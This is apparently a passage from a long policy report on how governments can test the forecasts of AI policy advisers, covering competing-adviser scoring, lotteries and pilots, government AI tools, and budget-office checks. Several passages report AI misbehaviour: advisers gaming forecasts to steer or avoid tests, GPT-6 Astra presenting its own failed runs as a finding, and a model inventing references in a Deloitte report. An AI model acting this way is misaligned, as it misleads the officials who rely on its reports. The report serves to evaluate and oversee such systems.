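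The other remedy is repeated retraining, which fits each new forecast to the latest outcome and so doesn't reward the system for changing that outcome. Under suitable conditions, this settles on a performatively stable forecast. In the bank example, though, a system that starts with a forecast of 50 percent would drift down to 10, and one that starts at 70 would drift up to 90. Retraining removes the incentive to cause a run, but how likely a run becomes still depends on the starting forecast.

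### Setting two advisers against each other

Hudson avoids both the lottery and the special scoring rules by using at least two advisers and rewarding each for the difference between its accuracy and the others'. If one adviser steers the government towards a policy whose effects are easy to predict, the others can predict them easily too, so it gains no advantage.

Suppose two advisers both give the subsidy a false 5 percent chance. The government adopts the training scheme, and the advisers score equally and earn nothing. If the second adviser switches to the true 60 percent, the government believes the more favourable forecast and adopts the subsidy. The second adviser then wins by 0.30, with an expected squared error of 0.24 against the first's 0.54. An adviser who exaggerates by giving the training scheme a 90 percent chance also loses, because the government adopts the scheme and an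 accurate rival scores better. Hudson proves that when both advisers do the best they can against each other, the government ends up with the policy it would choose if it knew the truth. The government can also average the two advisers' forecasts if its preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

The proof assumes that the advisers all know the true probabilities. In practice they may make the same mistake, as the forecasters of the Affordable Care Act's subsidies did, and then none of them can gain by correcting another.

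Hudson's experiments were also very small. They used a made-up world, generated by a neural network, with eight actions and eight outcomes, so we can't infer from them how two commercial AI systems would behave when advising on a budget. The training deliberately let forecasters benefit from influencing the decision. Without competition, forecasters became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and decisions stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and decisions kept improving. The experiments included forecasts that differed because parts of the network were randomly switched off, which is some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement.

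### Rollouts, pilots and close decisions

A government can get much of the benefit of a lottery without leaving the whole country's policy to chance. Suppose an adviser forecasts that a subsidy will raise youth employment by 3 percentage points and a training scheme will raise it by 1. The government has 40 districts and draws lots to give 36 the subsidy and four the training scheme. If the forecasts are right, youth employment in those four districts rises by 2 points less than it would have with the subsidy, an average loss of 0.2 points across the country. The government gets results for both policies in one round.

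Four districts give an imprecise estimate. If employment growth typically varies between districts by 2 points for other reasons, the estimated difference between the policies has a standard error of 1.05 points. If the training scheme were better by 1 point, the forecast difference would be wrong by 3 points, and the comparison would probably detect an error that large, but it could easily miss an error of 1 point. Splitting the districts equally reduces the standard error to 0.63 points but gives half the country the policy with the worse forecast.

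With a staggered rollout, every district eventually gets the same policy. If the government has enough staff to start the subsidy in ten districts every three months, it can choose the order by lot and use the waiting districts to estimate what would have happened without the subsidy. The adviser can file a new forecast before each wave, so the evaluator can see whether the adviser learns from earlier waves. But the comparison ends when the last ten districts join after nine months, and it does not test the rejected training scheme. Employers in waiting districts might also postpone hiring until the subsidy arrives, much as British high earners moved income between tax years, which would make the subsidy look more effective than it is.

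Pilots can test policies that the government later rejects. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes scoring experts on an observable stand-in for each policy's effects, so that their scores do not depend on which policy the government picks. Pilot results could be that stand-in. The government would try every shortlisted policy in a few towns, score the AI adviser on all the results, and then adopt one policy nationally without having to choose at random. The adviser could not avoid being tested on a policy by getting it rejected, unless its advice also decided the shortlist. Its accuracy on pilots might still be a poor guide to its accuracy on national effects.

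Choosing between two policies by lot risks the least when their forecasts are close. If the forecast is 3.0 points for the subsidy and 2.9 for the training scheme, choosing the training scheme loses 0.1 points if the adviser is right. A government could commit to drawing lots whenever the gap is below 0.3 points. However, an adviser that gained from avoiding a test could make its false forecast more extreme to widen the gap past 0.3.

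Some close decisions provide a way to test forecasts without a lottery. Suppose a ministry funds a scheme only in towns where the adviser forecasts at least 100 new jobs. Towns with forecasts of 99 and 101 are probably much alike, so comparing them shows the scheme's effect near the cut-off. The comparison does not show whether the adviser was right about a town with a forecast of 20, and it is misleading if local officials can adjust their town's figures to reach the cut-off.

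None of these methods works well for policies that have to apply everywhere at once. A central bank cannot set a different interest rate in four districts, and if a government varied corporate tax by district, firms could move their profits to wherever the rate was lowest.

### Objections to choosing by lot

A government that chooses policies by lottery will sometimes give people a policy it expects to be worse for them. This is easier to defend when the adviser has no record on policies of that kind, because the government then has little reason to be sure which policy is worse, but much harder when other evidence is strong or the possible harm is severe and permanent. Hudson proves that, with competing advisers, the government can restrict the lottery to policies it would be willing to adopt and still reward accurate forecasts about those. The guarantee doesn't cover the excluded policies,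 so a policy stays untested if every adviser wrongly forecasts that it would be a disaster.

Drawing lots also treats similar people differently. An unemployed person in one district gets a subsidy while a neighbour across the boundary gets a training course. Many governments already introduce programmes in stages, so some people have to wait anyway, and a lottery at least stops ministers from putting their own supporters first. Mexico's school subsidy, for example, went first to villages chosen at random. This defence of lotteries is weaker for a tax rise than for a new benefit, because the people chosen would pay more and could not refuse. Prior approval by the legislature partly substitutes for their consent.

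Ministers also have a political reason to refuse such tests. If a district gets the policy the adviser ranked second and it fails, opponents will quote the adviser's forecast at the next election. The minister can reply that the government was testing the adviser, but voters may not accept being part of a test.

Ministers may then be tempted to repeat the draw when they dislike the result, which would invalidate the scoring as well as the experiment. If they block four out of five draws that favour a rejected policy, its real chance of being chosen is 1 percent instead of 5. The evaluator would multiply the score of a forecast about that policy by 20 instead of 100, so the expected penalty for a false forecast would be a fifth of what was intended. An independent body could prevent this by collecting the forecasts first, drawing the lots in public and reporting any decision to override the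 result.

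## Governments' experience with AI in policy analysis

No government is known to have evaluated an AI adviser by choosing between policies at random. The best-documented government projects of 2026 mostly use AI for tasks other than forecasting, such as finding evidence, testing the wording of announcements and turning benefit rules into computer code. China Daily reports that more than 60 percent of member governments in surveys by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already used AI in policy analysis, forecasting and the design of public services. That figure combines several uses, so a ministry that uses AI only to search research papers could count the same as one that uses it to forecast tax revenue.

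### Finding evidence in British departments

Nesta, a British research foundation, has built Policy Atlas to help officials learn what other countries have tried. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version. An official types a question, such as how to persuade more households to install heat pumps. The tool searches an index of more than 250 million research publications, and Nesta was also testing an index of about 18 million government and think-tank documents. A language model screens the results for relevance and lists the interventions they describe. It rates each intervention from one to five for the strength of its evidence and for its likely impact.

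The impact rating is the closest Policy Atlas comes to a forecast, but it is easy to misread. It runs from one for speculative claims to five for strong causal evidence, so it mostly repeats the evidence rating. If a large randomised trial found that a reminder letter raised vaccination rates by half a percentage point, the letter could score five for both evidence and impact, and an official might conclude that it had a large effect.

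Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care (40 users) and the Cabinet Office (10 users) have tried Nesta's tool on live policy questions for several weeks. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports that they mainly valued it as a quick way to orient themselves. One research officer at the health department saved a great deal of time finding evidence, but took as long as before to understand and weigh it. Nesta collected this feedback from usage data, chat channels and interviews with people who had completed real tasks. The interviews would miss anyone who gave up, and the feedback could not show whether highly rated interventions went on to work.

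When Nesta described the early version, it was still developing tests of whether the tool finds the most relevant documents, extracts their contents accurately and reaches the same conclusions as experts. A tool that passed the last test would also repeat the experts' mistakes, such as overestimating the effects of interventions in their own field.

### What officials do without AI

Without AI tools, governments sometimes make policy with very little evidence. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), who used to run the British government's AI incubator, recalls seeing four men in a Downing Street room write policies overnight that were announced the next morning. Gilbert also describes a 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". Decades of research suggest that negative labels make other people expect someone to reoffend, but Gilbert found no clean causal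 study of whether the word "resident" reduces reoffending. A tool like Policy Atlas could have given ministers that research in minutes, but not an estimate of how many crimes the order would cause or prevent, because nobody had measured that.

Gilbert does describe a forecast that can be compared with an outcome, though people made it, not an AI system. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. It forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits and ran no pilot. The share of offenders who reoffended then fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22 percent more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

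In a hypothetical example, 450 of every 1,000 offenders reoffend before a reform, four times each on average, committing 1,800 offences. After the reform, 440 reoffend, 4.88 times each on average, committing about 2,150 offences. A forecast of fewer reoffenders would be right even though the number of offences had risen by 19 percent. An evaluator testing an AI adviser on such a reform would therefore have to choose the measure in advance, then wait two years for the reoffending figures.

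### Simulated citizens in Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has built a tool called Echo to help officials spot how the public might misread an announcement. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* gives the example of a British lockdown poster from 2021 that showed women cleaning, teaching and minding children while the only man sat on a sofa. The UK government withdrew it within days. An official using Echo pastes in a draft, and AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups react to it.

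GovTech tried Echo on a sample Budget announcement of $2 billion over three years to help employers raise low wages. A persona representing a small-business owner objected to the cost and the regulatory burden. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change after the three years, a question about the policy rather than its wording. This was a demonstration on one draft, not a trial with a group of officials. GovTech does not claim to predict public opinion and calls the reactions "hypotheses, not conclusions", to be followed up with real focus groups. Using simulated respondents this way is sound even when their accuracy is unknown.

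The business owner persona's objections matched concerns that employers had raised in earlier focus groups. This match shows that the persona can reproduce its source material, but not that it can anticipate new reactions. GovTech could test whether personas can do so by building them from nine focus groups and counting how many of a tenth group's objections they raise. It would also need to count the objections that the personas raise but the tenth group does not, because a tool that lists 50 possible complaints will probably include most of the real ones.

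### Turning benefit rules into code

American states publish the rules for food assistance and Medicaid in manuals that can exceed 1,000 pages, and programmers turn those rules into software that determines eligibility. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, describes four experiments on whether language models could help with this work. The researchers used GPT-4o in all four experiments and also used two public chatbots in the first.

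| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer general questions about who is eligible | 84% for current, state-specific information; 40% for completeness |
| Summarise food assistance rules from six states' manuals | 83–97% for accuracy; 35–63% for completeness |
| Fill in income and asset limits from memory, three states | 0% correct |
| Fill in the same limits with passages from the manuals | 100% correct |
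| Write a program for one Georgia rule, in three ways | One program partly correct, two incorrect |

The percentages in the first two rows are average marks out of five, not shares of correct answers. The lowest possible mark is one, or 20 percent, so 35 percent for completeness is very poor. One summary of Georgia's rules listed being aged 53 to 59 as a condition for food assistance, apparently because GPT-4o had mistaken a passage about work requirements for the general rules. More often the summaries were accurate but left out conditions, so a program that followed one faithfully would still be wrong about who is eligible.

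Giving GPT-4o the manuals solved most of the problem with numbers but introduced a new kind of error. The researchers' database lacked the passage on how long Georgia approves food assistance before a household must reapply, and GPT-4o filled in a wrong value when it should have left the field blank.

For the programming task, the researchers asked for code that decides whether a person in Georgia must register for work. A short prompt produced a program that crashed for some 16- and 17-year-olds because it used their school status without collecting it. A detailed prompt produced the best program. In the third approach, GPT-4o summarised the rule, outlined the program and then wrote it, but errors accumulated and the final program did not run. The outline, for example, exempted everyone who cares for another person, although the rule exempts only those who care for a young child or someone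 incapacitated.

An error that crashes a program is less dangerous than one that lets it run, because somebody notices a crash. Suppose a bill would end food assistance for people who fail to register but would exempt some carers, and 40,000 of a state's 60,000 carers qualify for the exemption. A program that exempted all 60,000 would run normally but leave 20,000 people out of its estimate of who might lose benefits.

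These error rates are poor evidence about current models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the programming test covered a single rule, and the two people who graded the answers in the first two experiments were not experts in the states' policies. Newer coding agents have matched a published study's results exactly when given its original code. But a number can still look plausible when an exemption has been omitted or a passage is missing, so reviewers should check for both.

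### A tested model with the wrong inputs

A government can avoid some of these errors by having the AI operate a microsimulation that analysts have already tested. The AI still has to translate an official's question into inputs for the microsimulation, and the analysts' tests do not cover that step.

Suppose a benefit pays £100 a week to a million people, and existing law will raise it to £104 in April. A minister asks what it would cost to pay £110 from April instead. The AI correctly enters £110 for the reform but leaves the baseline at today's £100. The model multiplies the £10 difference by 52 weeks and a million people, and reports a cost of £520 million. The correct difference is £6, which costs £312 million, so the reported figure is two-thirds too high even though the model's arithmetic is right.

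An analyst could catch a wrong baseline by reading the inputs before the run. Following one household through the calculation would help only if the analyst knew that its payment was due to rise to £104. The analyst could also have the AI reproduce an official costing made with the same model, since the error would usually show up as a mismatch.

Some reforms also need new code. If the minister wants to exempt carers and the model has no variable for caring, the AI must add one and decide which survey answers define a carer. Analysts tested the model without this code, so they would need to check the addition and confirm that the model still gives its old results when the new rule is switched off.

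### Public data and policy documents

Analysts have tested AI on some of the steps that lead up to a forecast. In *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) gave language models 35 tasks using the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Each record has a weight showing how many people it represents, and a model that ignores the weights gets population totals wrong. When the models could run code on the data, their accuracy on descriptive tasks ranged from 75 to 92 percent. Accuracy varied more on estimates of cause and effect, though ChatGPT 5.1 got all of those right. When the models had no access to the data, their errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

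An accuracy of 92 percent is less reassuring when a report needs many figures. If errors are independent, ten figures will all be correct 43 percent of the time at that accuracy, and 6 percent of the time at 75 percent accuracy. The test also used only questions with known answers, so a perfect score would show that a model can analyse existing data, not that it can predict the effect of a reform. Mathematica, the research company that ran the test, sells help with AI to government agencies, so it gains if they decide they need such evaluations.

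The quality of the source material also affects results. Nigenda and colleagues found that poorly labelled variables and weak documentation lowered accuracy in every model they tested. SEI, an environmental research institute, reports a "decisive improvement" in data quality from cleaning policy documents and extracting their tables separately before giving them to models. A ministry could get better results from its existing model by cleaning and documenting its files.

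Models have done worse at judging whether a claim is faithful to a policy report. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems at RAND on sorting such claims into six categories of truthfulness, including "unsupported" and "partly inaccurate". The systems were right 48 to 54 percent of the time. That is well above the 17 percent that guessing would score if the categories were equally common, but far too low for unsupervised work. The overall figure also treats all mistakes alike, although passing an invented claim as true is worse than confusing "unsupported" with "partly inaccurate", which would still alert an official to a problem.

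### Whole research tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has graded models on the work its staff do, including planning studies and analysing data. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those requiring judgement.

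*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, still fell short of the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of ability. A ministry choosing between them on that index would have missed the difference. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to make an AI adviser the only reviewer of its own forecasts.

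One error that Epoch's staff found could easily happen in a ministry, although Epoch's tasks are not policy forecasts and its staff set an unusually demanding standard. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

The equivalent in policy work would be a simulation that fails for 22 percent of households and records them as unaffected by a reform. Epoch's researchers caught the original error because they graded the work by hand. A simpler safeguard is to count the failed runs and read a few raw results before interpreting any.

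### Invented references in a government report

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government, for a fee of about A$440,000, on the computer system that penalises benefit claimants who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book and attributed it to another Sydney academic. He then found other invented references. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model.

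Looking up every reference before publication would have caught these errors and taken little effort. The government learned of them only because an outside reader happened to know the supposed author's field. Checking references helps less when the source exists but does not support the claim, a kind of mismatch the RAND systems often misjudged. It does not help with a forecast of next year's spending, because no source contains the answer.

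The department said that the report's recommendations had not changed after the false references were removed. Other evidence may have supported them. But if the recommendations did not depend on those references, correct ones would have been only weak evidence for them.

### Whether officials correct the AI

Governments often promise that an official will review an AI system's output, but this protects the public only if the official can tell good output from bad. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

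This is mildly reassuring, but the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. The predictions were also about individual people, not policies. Someone who trusts an algorithm as much as an expert may still trust both too much.

The number of times officials override an AI system does not show whether they make its forecasts more accurate. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a scheme will stay within its budget, and 80 are right. Two departments each reverse 20 of the 100 forecasts. If one reverses the 20 wrong forecasts and the other reverses 20 right ones, the first ends up with 100 correct forecasts and the second with 60.

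| | Wrong forecasts reversed | Right forecasts reversed | Final forecasts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials accept everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Department A | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| Department B | 4 | 16 | 68 |

Both departments could report that their staff had overruled the AI a fifth of the time. Department A's officials improved the forecasts, while Department B's did no better than if they had reversed 20 at random. A department would have to record the AI's forecast, the official's revision and the eventual outcome to know which of these had happened. Ideally it would also ask for the official's own forecast before showing the AI's, to reveal whether seeing the AI's forecast had led anyone to abandon a correct answer. The Policy Atlas pilots and the Echo demonstration were not designed to measure this.

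Officials may find errors harder to spot in text from a language model than in a spreadsheet. Digital Government Hub found that chatbots often gave wrong answers about benefits in a confident tone, which could mislead readers who did not know the rules. A minister's office asking about an unfamiliar policy could be misled in the same way.

### Errors that nobody reports

The Deloitte case became public because someone checked and the errors were easy to prove. A wrong elasticity in an unpublished costing would not come to light this way, and a department has little reason to announce that an AI system got a routine estimate right. A failure rate therefore cannot be calculated from published cases. If serious errors become known in five of 1,000 AI-assisted reports, there may have been only five bad reports, or there may have been 100, of which readers noticed one in 20.

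A random audit could distinguish these possibilities. If 100 of the 1,000 reports were bad, an auditor who thoroughly checked 50 would have about a half-percent chance of finding no bad ones. If only five were bad, the chance would be nearly 80 percent. The audit would catch false references and coding errors immediately, but it could assess forecasts only after their outcomes were known, and only if the department had kept the forecasts.

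In *Knowledge Twins*, Mulgan (2026) proposes that every ministry publish and keep updating an account of what effects it believes its policies have and why, using language models to combine the evidence. The idea is untested, but it would leave a record that outsiders could check. For the record to be useful for validation, a ministry would have to state the size of each effect, the date by which it expects the effect and the baseline it assumes. A ministry could defend "probation reform will cut reoffending" after almost any result unless it made the claim more specific, such as "10 percent fewer offences by 2018 than without the reform".

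## Official checks on policy models and what they would require of AI

A public modelling failure changed how the British government checks its models. In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that the transport company First would run trains on the West Coast Main Line. In October the department cancelled the competition for the contract because its own calculations were flawed. The government agreed to refund all four bidders' costs, which the legal news service Out-Law put at about £40 million.

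### How the rail contract went wrong

A train operator is usually a small company, and its owners lose little if it goes bankrupt. The department therefore required the owners to promise the operator a loan when a bid looked fragile. It ran each bid through a model with 500 possible paths for the economy and aimed for a loan large enough to keep the operator solvent in all but 4.4 percent of them.

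The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) identified two large errors. The model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash amounts for later years, which made the loans nearly 50 percent too small. The model also assumed that revenue would fall by about 1.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in GDP, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8. With 1.8 in the model, some loans would have been two or three times as large, and the loans the department requested left a bankruptcy risk of about 30 percent.

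Analysts had built the model to work out how the department and the operator would share the effects of a recession, not to set loans. The inquiry found no record that anyone had audited it. A committee of senior officials then departed from the published method and set the loans by its own judgement, and officials gave the minister an inaccurate account of how it had done so. Atkins, the department's technical adviser, had raised concerns at least three times. Correcting the arithmetic would not have been enough to save the competition. The National Audit Office blamed unclear responsibilities, stretched resources and weak governance as well as inadequate checking in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012).

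A department that asks a general-purpose language model for a costing is also using a model for something its developer did not specifically build it to do. The department would itself have to test the model for that use.

### From the Macpherson review to the AQuA Book

After the cancellation, Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed how departments checked their models. For HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), departments listed just under 500 "business critical" models, meaning those that drove major decisions or in which an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. All of them had been tested by their developers or reviewed by colleagues, but only about a third had been audited.

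The review made eight recommendations. Each model should have one senior owner throughout its life. Advice to ministers that relies on a model should summarise how analysts checked the model, and if they ran out of time, the department should report that. The review suggested external audits especially for complex models, those behind critical decisions, and those whose modellers might all think alike.

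The AQuA Book, first published in 2015, turned these ideas into guidance. The current edition, which the Government Analysis Function issued in 2025, divides the work among four roles.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | Requests the analysis and agrees that the plan will answer the question |
| Analyst | Designs, carries out and tests the analysis |
| Assurer | Reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors |
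| Approver | Scrutinises the work of both and signs it off |

One person may fill several roles on a quick task, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The amount of checking depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Analysis needs more checking if the method is new, if it reuses a model built for another purpose, or if the result will strongly affect the public. An AI forecast of a benefit reform could meet all three conditions.

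For black-box models such as AI, the book puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts' checks of the output. It tells analysts to consider held-out tests, automatic alarms for unexpected behaviour, and a plan for when to retrain the model. The approver must confirm that someone has dealt with the risks. Analysts may set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model.

This guidance leaves a gap when AI does both jobs. If one copy of a language model writes a costing and another reviews it, the department has formally filled both roles, but the two copies are likely to miss the same errors and, as in Epoch AI's tests, to favour their own output. A sensible reading of the rule would require the assurer to be a person who can reach a view without that model.

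### How budget offices check forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) checks the British government's policy costings before publication. The department responsible for a policy writes a note with its estimate and assumptions, and OBR staff question it until they consider the figure "reasonable and central". The OBR can also disagree publicly and use its own figure, or announce that it had too little time or information to judge (*Policy costings and our forecast*, OBR, 2014). It could not certify three costings in the 2018 Budget (OBR, 2018) and two in spring 2022 (OBR, 2022). Before its October 2026 forecast, it asked for more information or changes on many of the drafts it received.

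This procedure assumes that a costing follows from its stated assumptions. If the OBR doubts an elasticity, the tax authority can enter another and show how the revenue changes. A language model might write that it assumed an elasticity of 0.35 without using that number in its forecast. The OBR could test this by having the system repeat the forecast with 0.45. That change should remove more than three-quarters of the revenue from Britain's 50 percent tax rate, so if the forecast barely moved, the OBR would know that the explanation was unreliable.

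AI could also overload the staff who check costings. A department can use it to generate fifty costing notes in an afternoon, but OBR staff would still have to read them.

The OBR rates the uncertainty of each costing's data, behavioural assumptions and modelling, then gives the costing an overall rating. Its *Policy costings* page publishes these ratings back to 2014. In most cases nobody can tell whether the costings with the worst ratings proved least accurate, because the OBR does not routinely re-estimate policies once they are in force. It says there are too many to do so. One exception is *A review of welfare policy costings*, which examined ten major changes from 2010 in detail and found that all the welfare measures announced that year together saved about a third less than forecast.

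British law also requires the OBR to assess its overall accuracy at least once a year. In March 2024 it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) shows that tax and other receipts matched the forecast, but spending was £64 billion higher. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and a later Budget raised departments' spending. The OBR divides such errors between changes in how statisticians record the data, later policy changes, economic surprises and other factors, so that it does not blame its models for policy decisions made after the forecast.

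In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) also checks its own forecasts. It calculated that it had overestimated the 2025 federal deficit by 0.7 percent of GDP, or by 0.3 percent if customs duties are left out. Leaving them out removes most of the effect of the new tariffs from the measured error, but CBO notes that the tariffs also changed receipts from income and corporate taxes, which this adjustment misses. In a separate review, CBO compares its economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the administration and private forecasters.

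These annual reviews mostly test baselines, but the OBR's 2026 report also makes a first check of the multipliers the OBR uses to estimate how government spending affects growth. It concludes that the multipliers applied to the October 2024 Budget were probably not too low, but this conclusion is based on one package of policies and one year of growth.

### Which checks would work for AI

| Existing check | Use for an AI adviser |
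|---|---|
| A named owner | Works unchanged |
| Yearly comparison with outcomes | Works unchanged |
| Comparison with rival forecasters | Works unchanged |
| Separate analyst and assurer | Works if the assurer does not rely on the same AI |
| Questioning a costing note | Needs repeat runs with different assumptions |
| Uncertainty ratings | The modelling grade needs evidence from tests, since staff cannot inspect the method |
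| Publishing source code | Reveals little about the forecast |

The first three checks work however a forecast was produced, but the usefulness of publishing code depends on the method. CBO (2026) planned to release new modelling tools, source code and technical documentation during the year, which lets an outsider follow a calculation from start to finish. The equivalent code for a language model may do little more than send it a question. The forecast depends on billions of numbers set in training, which developers often keep secret and nobody can read as a set of assumptions.

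### What current AI rules require

Rules written for AI add little, because they focus on decisions about particular people. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to test, monitor and supervise "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. A system that rejects benefit claims clearly qualifies, but a forecast behind a regulation that cuts the same benefit for everyone might not, because an agency could argue that officials also weighed other evidence. The memorandum does not bind CBO, which is part of Congress.

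The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its main testing and oversight duties for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that judge whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, but not systems that forecast what raising those benefits would cost. A bad forecast could nevertheless affect far more people than a bad decision on one claim. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting how they trained and tested a model, but they do not have to show that it can forecast policy effects. A ministry that wants such evidence will have to demand it when buying the system.

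### How long a track record takes

Suppose an AI adviser gives an 80 percent range for the effect of each reform, but only 65 percent of the true effects fall within those ranges. GPT-5.1 had almost exactly this fault in Vivalt's test, and it was detectable because the test had hundreds of questions. A government that adopts five reforms a year would take much longer to notice it.

The number of forecasts needed is

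*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.8 − 0.65)]² ≈ 62.

Using 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly judging a well-calibrated adviser to be overconfident or underconfident to about 5 percent. Using 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the overconfident adviser. With 62 forecasts, about 50 effects should fall inside a well-calibrated adviser's ranges and about 40 inside the overconfident adviser's. The evaluator would reject an adviser's claim that its ranges contain 80 percent of effects if 43 or fewer fell inside them.

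| True coverage of a stated 80% range | Forecasts needed | Years at five reforms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 3 |
| 65% | 62 | 12 |
| 75% | 528 | 106 |

A government can therefore detect gross overconfidence within one parliament, but it will never detect mild overconfidence from its own reforms. Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the wait for each result and hold only if somebody can measure the policy's effect afterwards. They are also calculated as if the forecasts were independent, although one recession can spoil all five in a year. If the success of forecasts made in the same year has a correlation of 0.25, five of them carry as much information as two and a half independent ones, and 12 years becomes 25.

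### Models that change before the results arrive

Developers replace language models within months. A ministry could keep a frozen copy if its contract let it run the model after the developer withdrew it. The copy would be more useful as a fixed standard that each new version has to beat than as a source of advice. Continuing to use it for advice would let every result count towards the same record, but by the twelfth year officials would be relying on a system far behind those that lobbyists and opposition parties use.

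Retesting a new version on old questions takes little effort, but the answers may have leaked into its training data. It is safer to give both versions questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If they make nearly the same forecasts for 40 pending reforms, the old version's record is some evidence of the new one's accuracy. If they often disagree, the new version needs its own track record, and evaluators can start by examining the reforms on which the forecasts differ.

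Pooling results across governments is faster. Ten governments with five reforms each a year would produce 62 forecasts in about 15 months if the forecasts were independent. But an energy crisis or a pandemic would affect all ten. With a correlation of only 0.1 between forecasts made in the same year, the pool would need about seven years, compared with 17 for one government. Pooling can also hide local failures, because an adviser that is reliable on Danish taxes and poor on Greek ones may look acceptable on average. Governments would also have to measure effects in the same way, which they rarely do now.

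A ministry can also keep a record of forecast accuracy for its whole procedure, including the prompts, the data and the human review. The UK Office for Budget Responsibility's record since 2010 is already of this kind, since its staff and models have changed. But past accuracy is a weaker guide to future accuracy after the ministry replaces the AI model that makes the forecasts.

### Keeping a register of forecasts

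None of these methods works unless someone keeps the forecasts. A public register would record each one before the government decides, with its date, the policy, the alternative, the outcome to be measured, the forecast range and the exact version of the model. Keeping the register would take little clerical work but carry more political risk, because opponents could quote a discouraging forecast for a policy that ministers chose anyway.

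Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. A forecast of a tax rise could make people bring income forward, as they did before Britain's 50 percent rate, even if ministers had not decided anything. The AQuA Book asks departments to list their business-critical models every year, but lets them leave out models for policies under development and models that might change people's behaviour if they were made public.

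A ministry can meet this objection by sealing a forecast, which means publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, and releasing the text later. Anyone can then recalculate the code to check that the text is the same, because changing a single word would produce a different code. But a ministry could seal ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, so the register must number every entry and set a date for opening it. The register should also include rejected policies. The OBR receives costing notes for many more policies than the government announces, and it keeps the rest confidential.

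Each entry also needs a simple forecast for comparison, such as no change or the average effect of similar past policies. An analyst can often produce one in an hour. This is a serious test, because assuming no change predicted the total caseload more accurately than many versions of TRIM2 did. However, an unprecedented reform has no similar past policies to average.

A language model can give a different answer each time it is run, so an official could run it repeatedly and submit only the most convenient answer. Disclosing the prompts and model versions guards against this problem, which older models had to a lesser degree. Suppose a model's estimates of a scheme's cost are normally distributed with a mean of £600 million and a standard deviation of £80 million, and a minister wants a figure below £500 million. One run has about an 11 percent chance of producing such a figure, and ten runs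 have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one. Rewording the question between runs makes it even easier to get a low figure. The ministry should therefore log every run automatically and decide in advance how it will combine the results.

Developers may object that full prompts reveal commercial secrets, and ministries may object that they reveal confidential plans. Both can show the logs to an auditor immediately and publish them later. The auditor needs the full logs because the final prompt alone doesn't show how many others were tried before it.

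### Checking the checkers

To replicate a forecast, outside researchers first repeat it with the same model, prompts and data to see whether they get a similar answer. They then change choices that a competent analyst could have made differently, as the National Research Council's panel did with its 16 versions of TRIM2. The main obstacle is that a government would have to let outsiders use confidential tax records, probably in a secure room. Replication with the same model will also reproduce any mistake the model makes consistently.

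British departments already have people who could help check AI output. The tax authority has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models. The energy department trains reviewers on a model in which colleagues have planted errors. A ministry could use the same method to measure how well its reviewers check AI output. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, along with 30 genuine ones. If they catch genuine errors at the same rate, this suggests there are about 50 in total, with 20 still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the genuine errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely if the planted errors are simple slips.

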